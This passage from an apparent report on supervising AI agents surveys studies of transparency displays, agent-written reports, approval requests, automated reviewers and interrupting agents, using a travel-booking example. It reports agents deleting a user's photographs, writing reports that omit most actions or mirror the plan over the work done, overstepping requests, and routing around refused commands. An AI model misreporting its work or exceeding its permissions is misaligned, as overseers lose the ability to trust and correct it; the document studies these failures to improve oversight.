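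| Convoy routes | No reason; a reason; a reason and the age of the information | Best route choices with the reason alone | No increase with the reason alone | Lowest with the reason alone |

The convoy result suggests that designers shouldn't add details just because they are available. Participants made better choices when the agent explained a change of route with "Dense fog ahead". When the agent also said that this information was an hour old, the benefit disappeared, perhaps because participants didn't know how to interpret an hour-old fog report. They also trusted the agent more with the two displays that led to worse choices. In a second convoy experiment, where participants could see information about both routes, the agent's reasons didn't seem to help anyone, and they hurt the performance of people prone to complacency.

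Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that showing an agent's uncertainty helped drone operators, mainly by leading them to reject bad plans, but gave no advantage with the squad robot. They concluded that researchers still had to find out where, and in what format, uncertainty was worth displaying.

Results from other experiments are also mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 of these experiments, eight based on the three-level model. Transparency tended to help people who judged an agent's proposals or supervised its work, usually without adding to their workload. Of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found no effect. Licensed nuclear operators responded faster to problems when displays showed what automation was doing to individual components.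 But when an agent ran the whole plant, they detected fewer deviations if it had its own displays than if it didn't. A language-model agent that handles an entire job is more like the plant-wide agent than the component-level automation.

An agent's reliability also affects how much a display helps. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an automated adviser that was correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. With a more detailed display, people no longer rejected correct advice more often when the adviser was less reliable. But the display did not reduce how often people accepted wrong advice from the more reliable adviser. People probably check an adviser less when it is usually right, and a display can't help someone who isn't checking the advice, so this problem may get worse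 as agents improve.

All of these decisions were also simpler than an agent's work. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the experiments on the three-level model treated each decision as "a frozen slice of time", unaffected by earlier ones. But an agent's early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards.

### What agent interfaces show

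In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Washington call the information an agent displays about its work a trace. They say current traces contain planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and screenshots. Most of these fit the first two levels.

| Level | Typical feature of an agent interface | In the travel booking |
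|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Action log, live browser view, screenshots, current step | "Searching for hotels" |
| 2. Reasoning | Displayed reasoning, a motive beside each action, references | "This hotel is closest to the conference" |
| 3. Outcomes and uncertainty | Forecast of consequences, usually missing | "This purchase will leave $760, and nobody can refund it" |

Level 3, the forecast of what will follow from the agent's actions, is usually missing. A plan preview doesn't provide this forecast, because it lists only what the agent intends to do. Definitions vary, however, and *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) counts planned actions as level 3. Under that definition, a designer could claim to cover all three levels without forecasting any consequences.

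One reason for the gap may be that logs are easy to display and developers need them anyway. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports that people who built multi-agent systems saw visibility into the agents' inner workings mainly as a tool for developers. A developer looking for a bug needs to know what the agent did and what information it had, while the user of a finished product has more reason to ask what the agent is about to do with their money or files.

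A user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, to clean up a desktop, and family photographs disappeared in the process. "Cleaning up the desktop" is an accurate level 1 description, and "removing files that are no longer needed" is a plausible level 2 reason, but neither would warn the user about the photographs. Before the deletion, a level 3 display would show how many files were about to be removed, how many of them were photographs, and whether the user could restore them. Ordinary software can count the files and check for a backup, so the forecast doesn't have to depend on the model's judgment.

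### When the agent writes its own account

The main obstacle to using the three-level model with language-model agents is the source of the information. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the display showed the adviser's actual calculation. The adviser sometimes failed to count a hazard on a vehicle's route, such as a thunderstorm. The hazard's symbol was then missing from the chart on the more detailed display, so a careful participant could catch the mistake.

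A language model's displayed reasoning is generated text, and it may leave out something that influenced the action. Suppose the travel agent picks a hotel that the booking site labeled "Recommended", but explains only that the hotel is close to the conference. A developer could repeat the search many times with and without the label. If the agent picks the hotel much more often with the label but never mentions it, the explanation is leaving out part of the cause. The manager sees only one run and can't discover this from the explanation alone.

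Agents also write the report that users read at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan and final report with the log of its tool calls. The harness records that log automatically, so the agent doesn't write it. The researchers measured how much the report left out:

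$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that the report refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, for an omission score of about 0.91. A language model that tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone recovered about a fifth of them.

An honest report can have a high omission score. Reports contained about four claims on average, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. If the travel agent made 44 tool calls and its report made four claims, the omission score would be at least 1 − 4/44, or 0.91, even if every claim was true. Users want to know about a deleted folder but not about every search, and an average over all actions can't show how often reports leave out something as serious as the deletion.

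More worryingly, reports covered about as much of the work in sessions that later needed human correction as in sessions that didn't, so a user can't take a fuller report as a sign that the work went well. Also, the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Some developers already use the plan as a stand-in for what the agent did. If they compare it with the report, the two may agree even though the agent did something else.

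These measurements cover reports more than reasoning, because only 11.5% of the sessions included any separate reasoning text, and half of those passages were no longer than about 40 characters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the developers were probably seeing summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out further details.

It is also unclear how often the reports were false. The researchers used a language model to check claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reviewer found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A product that relies on one model to check another's report could have the same weakness.

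### Why seeing more may not be enough

Suppose the agent displayed a complete and accurate record. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh argue that most users still couldn't supervise it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, list four things that oversight requires:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails;
- observation of its actions;
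- control over what it may do;
- intervention in time to matter.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. But adding a prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the work, and Passi and Singh found that developers of the agents they observed tended to provide buttons and approval prompts while neglecting knowledge and observation.

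Raw records don't solve the problem, because they are too long to read. In one example, researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A user could probably have looked up the answer faster than they could read the messages. Following the work live is even harder, because the user has to find the important detail before the agent acts on it.

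Passi and Singh also reject the agent's displayed reasoning as a substitute for an audit. They cite research showing that it can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They describe it as an explanation produced after the work, but many agents write out reasoning before each action. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the action, but it may still omit other factors that influenced it.

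Experiments with users support much of their argument. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people use Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype. One participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. When participants asked the agent to compare the prices of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

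The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Showing a reasonable-looking process can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing.

For the last study, with another 12 people, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

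| Measure | Effect of the new interface |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | 0.65 lower |
| Accuracy of the final judgment | 0.18 higher, not a meaningful difference |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 higher |

With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. But the increase in misplaced confidence is a serious drawback for a tool meant to expose mistakes.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people who inspected an agent's work. They ran tests and examined outputs but still failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

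### What traces are still good for

Developers still have reason to show the process. Passi and Singh describe a case from a biology laboratory in which only a review of the process revealed an agent's mistake. Researchers asked the agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong", passed the automatic check.

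The reviewers in that case were specialists who knew the proper method and had time to investigate. An office manager has neither that knowledge nor the time. The practical disagreement is therefore more about who should have to read the records than about whether to keep them. Passi and Singh want builders to show users a few cues chosen for the task, and organizations to insist on access to full logs when something goes wrong.

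Their best example of such a cue is a simple graph. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so the lines that track them should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, the researcher can tell within seconds that something has gone wrong. The graph can't reveal some errors, such as labels shifted by a single video frame.

When participants in the Magentic-UI study returned to a task, they liked having summaries and screenshots to remind them what had happened. A summary is more useful if each claim links to the part of the log that supports it, so that the user can check one surprising item without reading the whole log.

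Software can also do some of the reading. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether automated monitors can find consequential choices that an agent didn't bring to the user's attention, such as an assumption about an incomplete request or a departure from the user's instructions. The monitor must also locate the supporting evidence, so a person can verify a short passage of the log, which is much faster than searching all of it. This matters because the checking model in the coding study readily accepted unsupported claims.

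### A status message for the travel booking

Suppose the manager has confirmed that the $6,000 doesn't have to cover conference fees. The agent has bought two of the four tickets and is about to ask for approval to buy the rest. A status message could cover all three levels in a few lines:

| Level | Message | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | "Goal: travel for four within $6,000. Bought: two tickets, $1,300. Next: two more tickets at $650 each, then four rooms at $220 a night for three nights." | Airline confirmations, payment records and the approved plan |
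| 2. Reasoning | "Direct flights chosen over connecting flights at $590 to save time. Limits applied: $6,000 in total. Limit on room price: none." | Search log and saved settings, but the model's own text for the reason |
| 3. Outcomes and uncertainty | "Expected total: $5,240, leaving $760. The tickets are nonrefundable. Waiting until tomorrow could add about $120 to the remaining fares." | Ordinary arithmetic, the airline's rules and an estimate from past fares |

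The most useful part of the message may be "Limit on room price: none", because it shows that the agent doesn't have the company's limit of $200 a night. If the developer gives each common limit a fixed space in the message, the manager can see that this one is empty. The empty space works like the missing thunderstorm symbol on the drone display.

The tickets should also appear with the travelers' names. If someone withdraws, the manager can then see at once whether the agent has already bought that person's ticket.

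The manager doesn't need this message after every search. It would be most useful just before a purchase or when the expected total changes, with a link to the full log. If the message has to be shorter, the stated reason for choosing direct flights is a good candidate to cut, because it is the only part that relies entirely on the model's own account, and the manager can judge the choice from the two fares.

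## Asking for approval without exhausting the reviewer

A status message helps only if the manager looks at it, but an approval request holds up one specific action until the manager says yes or no.

Suppose the request reads "Approve payment of $650?" To answer it well, the manager has to read it, remember whose ticket it is and that one traveler has withdrawn, take the time to check, and know enough about fares to recognize a bad one. Agent users often lack the attention, context, time or expertise to do this.

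### What people do with permission requests

People paid little attention to permission requests even before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes earlier security research, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and that people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit.

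Agent users describe similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 48% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

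Careful reading doesn't help if the request leaves out the context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

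Reviewers also have limited time and expertise. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would while also keeping track of the agent's plan.

### Why watching is harder than doing

The human factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is happening, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the resulting "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, in which people who only monitor a task lose situation awareness.

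Complacency adds to this, because people check a system less closely when it usually works. It differs from lost skill. A complacent manager could spot the wrong date on a ticket but doesn't look, whereas a manager who hasn't booked a trip in years may look and not realize that the connection is too short. A break might help the complacent manager but not the one who is out of practice.

Approval requests give the person something to do, but clicking "Approve" doesn't give them practice at the task itself, such as booking flights.

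### How users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest field study of agent supervision. It draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to run agents on its models. The API data covered many kinds of agent, but the researchers could see only one tool call at a time. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

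| Measure | Less experience or simpler tasks | More experience or harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for experienced users |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87%, for the simplest tasks | 67%, for highly complex tasks |
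| Claude Code's clarifying questions | Least frequent on the simplest tasks | More than twice as frequent on the most complex |

Experienced users approved less and interrupted more. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experience simply makes users passive. But users who review every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, or may give the agent harder tasks.

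The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users caught the important mistakes. Users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap grew with task difficulty. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

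### How many bad actions people catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and figures Anthropic published in August 2026 put the rate at 97%. We can't infer carelessness from these rates alone, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see whether reviewers notice it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

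Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, stopped 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that it missed, so adding human review would have raised that share by less than one percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making automatic review the default. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the automatic reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

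People did better in an experiment that more closely resembled the travel booking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day that included an airport trip. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

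| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens actions first | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The screening model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the user, so people in that group had the same chances to refuse them as people who saw every request. Seeing fewer requests did not make them refuse more. Two minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

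The rules group did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. That postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveler might welcome a call to confirm a flight. But 74% of those asked let the agent read private messages, which is harder to explain. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

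### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can review, so people take shortcuts. They also practice the underlying work less and gradually lose the knowledge needed to catch mistakes. If developers then use approvals as a training signal for the next model, they may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that further discourage scrutiny.

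The evidence is much stronger for the start of this argument than for the end. The table includes some results that the paper doesn't cite.

| Claim | Measured in people using agents | Inferred from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls as requests accumulate | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Research on repeated medical alerts and on supervising drones |
| People rely on shortcuts | Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who judged the work by its plan or by passing tests | People took a chatbot's fluent style as a sign of accuracy |
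| People lose the skills they need | Students who used coding agents understood the code less well, and some developers report feeling distant from their code | Signs of lost skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies |
| Training rewards poor supervision | No measurement | People prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them |

None of these studies follows agent users for months to see whether they get worse at catching mistakes. The testers' decline could have been ordinary fatigue that a night's sleep would cure. It is reasonable to worry that people could lose some of their ability to supervise for good, but the evidence comes mainly from other kinds of automation.

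Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Add friction at important moments | Ask what an approval depends on, such as all four people still attending |
| Choose what needs approval | Group related actions into one review, after software has checked what it can |
| Monitor the quality of review | Plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it |
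| Train and practice | Have reviewers regularly do the task without the agent |
| Limit the workload | Schedule breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs |
| Design the reviewer's role | Choose someone who knows the work, and don't reward them for speed |

They warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to evaluate staff. Rotations and planted errors would also be excessive for an office manager booking one trip, whose practical options are friction and better-chosen requests.

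Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These points explain why adapting might be harder, but they don't show that people can't do it, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some do.

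Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. This is partly right, but tired people may not read an explanation, and a wrong one can mislead them. Better tools also can't fix a schedule that has someone approving requests all day.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has shown this, and that training on people's approval could make matters worse if those people are tired.

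Automatic review poses a harder problem for their position. If a model catches far more dangerous commands than a person does, it makes sense to give it the routine checks. But then, as in Bainbridge's irony, the person gets even less practice, and the few cases that still reach them will be the difficult ones.

### Choosing which actions need approval

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Designers have more options than these two.

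| What needs approval | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | No one has to decide in advance what matters | Routine requests use up the reviewer's attention |
| Actions that are costly or hard to undo | Few requests, all worth reading | Someone has to classify the actions correctly |
| Actions the agent is unsure about | Can catch unusual problems no rule covers | No request when the agent is confidently wrong |
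| Nothing until the work is finished | No interruptions | Too late for a nonrefundable ticket |

Approving every action can work for a short job, as Yan's results suggest. For longer ones, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how extra requests could make an agent less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, then becomes less reliable after $C$ requests. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number $\ell$ is

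$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With $C = 25$, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The pattern matters more than the numbers, because no one has fitted this curve to real people.

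Deciding when to ask based on an action's possible harm and reversibility could remove most requests. Only 0.8% of the API tool calls in Anthropic's field study appeared irreversible, although nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of users said they already looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers recommend that requests make clear whether the user can undo the action. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent refused one command may try another way to do the same thing.

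Some irreversible actions look harmless. Searching for a fare doesn't commit the manager to anything, but if the agent enters the travelers' passport numbers on an unfamiliar website, no one can take them back. A rule about reversibility therefore has to cover disclosing information as well as spending money.

The agent's own uncertainty can usefully supplement such a rule but not replace it, because an agent that is sure the traveler who withdrew is still coming won't ask for approval.

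Reviewing an agent's work at the end suits actions that are easy to reverse, but even then it can be better to check partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed that users who found an error at the end had to trace it back to its source, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. They built a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time overall. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single review at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

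### Forty requests or four

Suppose the travel agent takes 40 actions, including four purchases of nonrefundable tickets, and the manager has half an hour for approvals. The manager can spend 45 seconds on each request if the agent asks about every action, or seven and a half minutes if it asks only about the purchases.

As before, the agent has a one-in-five chance of wasting a $650 ticket, for an average loss of $130. Suppose that mistakes in the other 36 actions, such as reserving the wrong room, would cost $20 on average to fix later. Assume too that a tired manager reviewing all 40 requests catches 30% of mistakes, while a fresh one reviewing only four catches 90%.

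| | No requests | 40 requests | 4 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from wasted tickets | $130 | $91 | $13 |
| Cost of fixing other mistakes | $20 | $14 | $20 |
| Manager's time | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| **Total** | **$150** | **$125** | **$53** |

With four requests, the manager misses every mistake in the reversible actions, but those are cheap. The result depends heavily on how much the manager's attention suffers:

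| Mistakes caught with 40 requests | Mistakes caught with 4 requests | Total cost with 40 | Total cost with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no fatigue) | 90% | $35 | $53 |
| 70% (mild fatigue) | 90% | $65 | $53 |
| 30% (severe fatigue) | 90% | $125 | $53 |
| 10% (close to Anthropic's testers) | 17% | $155 | $148 |

Asking for approval of every action would be better if the manager never tired. With a manager as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, four requests would save only $2 over having none, and 40 would cost more than they saved. Cutting the number of requests is therefore not enough, because the manager also has to be likely to notice a mistake in the ones that remain.

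Whether the manager notices that a traveler has withdrawn depends partly on what the request contains. "Approve payment of $650?" doesn't mention the traveler. "Buy a nonrefundable $650 ticket for Dana, who was attending as of Monday?" might remind the manager that Dana has since emailed to withdraw. Before sending the request, ordinary software could also check the name against the current attendee list, which would catch the mistake even if the manager had stopped reading the requests.

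## Letting the user interrupt, redirect and take over

The manager can stop one purchase by refusing an approval request, but that doesn't update the agent's task. Dana has withdrawn and the trip is now for three people, so the manager has to change the job while it is running.

To be directable, an agent must do three things. It must receive the user's message, although many agents read new messages only between actions. It must then safely stop or finish the current action, because a payment that may or may not have gone through is harder to deal with than one that clearly did. Finally, it must change the rest of the plan without losing work that is still valid.

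People can step in to different degrees:

| Control | What happens | In the travel booking | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent starts no new actions but keeps its place | The manager halts the purchases to check who is coming | A payment already submitted still goes through |
| Redirect | The person changes the goal or plan, and the agent continues | "Book for three" | The agent keeps following part of the old plan |
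| Take over | The person does the next steps | The manager phones the hotel | The manager doesn't know what the agent has already done |
| Hand back | The agent resumes after the person's work | The agent buys the remaining tickets | The agent repeats or undoes what the manager did |

Users who take over from an agent face a risk that worried aviation researchers, whose crews took control late and unprepared. When the user hands control back, the agent may be unprepared too, because it can't see what the user did outside its browser, such as making a phone call. Even a short interruption can make an agent lose its place. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice agents returned to the right step of a business procedure after a caller interrupted. Closed models did so more reliably than open-weight ones, and their performance fell about a third as fast as conversations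 grew longer.

### Steering in current products

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt about 9% of its turns. They can also redirect it by sending a steering message. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a steering message waits in a queue until the tool calls in progress finish, whereas an interruption discards the rest of the current turn. The handbook recommends steering for changes that aren't urgent, because interrupting wastes work. But a queued message arrives too late to stop a tool call already in progress, such as a ticket purchase.

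ChatGPT lets users refine a request while it is still producing a long response. Magentic-UI lets users take over the agent's browser. *CohortFlow* (2026) describes a similar research system, CowPilot, in which a person and an agent can alternate actions on a website.

Some newer systems handle messages according to their purpose. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across several devices, distinguishes a reply to the agent's question, a steering message that changes the current turn, and a request queued for a later turn. The agent handles steering messages at safe points, such as between actions, and can accept or reject them, but it doesn't undo actions it has already taken.

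*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent trained to distinguish between the kinds of messages a user might send while it works. If the user asks about progress, the agent answers briefly while the work continues. If the user clarifies the request, it updates the affected parts of the plan and notifies any agents working on them. If the user gives it a new objective, it starts a new task but carries over whatever is still valid.

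The user needs to see whether a message to the agent has had an effect. The interface in *Plover* (2026) shows whether the agent is executing, paused, replanning or waiting for the user. Without such a display, the user could mistake an agent that is waiting for a web page for one that has paused.

### When the request changes partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents adapt when a user changes a request partway through a task. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and shop-management software. A language model altered each original request and wrote a later user message that fixed it. These messages were additions, which supplied a missing detail, revisions, which corrected a mistake, or retractions, which removed an unwanted condition.

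The agent first worked on the altered request without interruption. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. A run succeeded only if its result matched the corrected request.

| Model | Success after an addition | After a revision | After a retraction | Extra output tokens per task after an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
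| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 138 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% | 671 (22%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% | 1,699 (44%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% | 186 (20%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 38 (13%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% | 89 (3%) |

Agents that never received the message succeeded on 8% to 13% of the tasks that needed an addition and at most 5% of those that needed a revision. They succeeded on 13% to 30% of the tasks that needed a retraction, since an agent that obeys an unnecessary condition can still get the right answer. The models therefore did use the new information. But the researchers did not test the agents with the correct request from the start, so the results don't separate failures caused by the interruption from failures on tasks that were too hard anyway.

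Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. Only about one in ten of the tasks unfinished after 10 actions were completed by action 30, which suggests that a user should check on the agent soon after making a change.

Additions raised the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, much more than the number of actions. The increase was often largest on tasks that the agent failed with or without the message. Revisions and retractions usually reduced token use, probably because an uninterrupted agent kept working on a faulty request.

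An agent may acknowledge a user's correction without acting on it. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from a different place. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. An agent booking travel could make the same mistake by replying "Booking for three" while the hotel site is still set to four guests.

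The paper also reports that weaker models cope worse with later interruptions. That result needs checking, because several rows of the supporting table are identical for different models.

Newer models have replaced all six, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's best agents. More recently, *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a related failure in small models by interrupting search agents with follow-up questions. For example, after an agent worked out that a basketball player belonged to the Harlem Globetrotters, the user might ask how many countries the team had played in. Agents trained only on fixed questions often found the evidence for the new question but still answered the old one.

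Training on interrupted searches raised accuracy on these tests from 11% to 31% for one model and from 37% to 45% for another, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. At least part of the problem therefore seems to come from training agents on requests that never change.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A message can also arrive before the model has finished reasoning about its next step. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models at points from 10% to 90% of the way through their reasoning on math and programming problems. They found that each kind of interruption led to a characteristic failure.

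| Interruption | Failure | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer now | Reasoning leakage | Continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to 10 times as long |
| Answer faster | Panic | Abandoned its reasoning almost at once and often answered wrongly, with accuracy falling by up to 30% on hard problems |
| New information about the problem | Self-doubt | Questioned the update and continued with the old problem |

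Accuracy fell by up to 60% when new information came late in the reasoning. Self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors after an update, although the GPT-OSS model family rarely showed it.

The researchers reduced the model's self-doubt by adding a sentence to the prompt after the update, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the easier math tests but only partly on harder math and programming.

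The same sentence could be dangerous in an agent that reads web pages, because a page can contain text that imitates a message from the user. The harness would have to add the sentence itself, and only to messages that came through the user's own channel.

The researchers mainly tested open-weight models on self-contained problems, so the rates may not carry over to agents. Commercial interfaces generally don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning, so the researchers could only approximate the test on a closed model.

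### Deciding what to undo

After a change, an agent that reuses all its earlier work may leave parts that no longer fit, while one that starts again may spoil parts that were right, as *GitHarness* (2026) points out. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, base the choice on whether each action can be undone. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | In the travel booking |
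|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Search for flights |
| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Save a draft itinerary |
| Compensable | The agent can make up for it at some cost | Cancel a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing acceptable makes up for it | Buy a ticket with no refund or credit |

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on its terms as well as the type of action. A hotel booking with free cancellation is reversible until the deadline, but may not be afterward.

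From these definitions, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a compensable action conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it. If an irreversible action conflicts, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. The proofs are short because the conclusions follow almost directly from the definitions. In practice, they mean that a better model can't recover the money spent on a nonrefundable ticket, though choosing a different fare or buying later might have saved it.

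Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, then works as follows:

1. It goes through the agent's record from the beginning and asks a language model whether each compensable or irreversible action still fits the new request.
2. It stops at the first one that doesn't and keeps everything before it.
3. It reverses or compensates for that action and every later one, with a separate procedure for irreversible actions.
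4. It discards the agent's reasoning from that point and plans the rest of the job again.

To show that this is the best place to go back to, they add up the cost of keeping only the first $k$ steps:

$$\text{cost}(k) = C_{\text{comp}}(k) + C_{\text{waste}}(k)$$

$C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of compensating for the later steps, and $C_{\text{waste}}$ is the value of the discarded work. Both fall as $k$ rises, so the agent should keep as many steps as it can. If the first conflict is at step $i$, the agent can keep at most $i-1$ steps.

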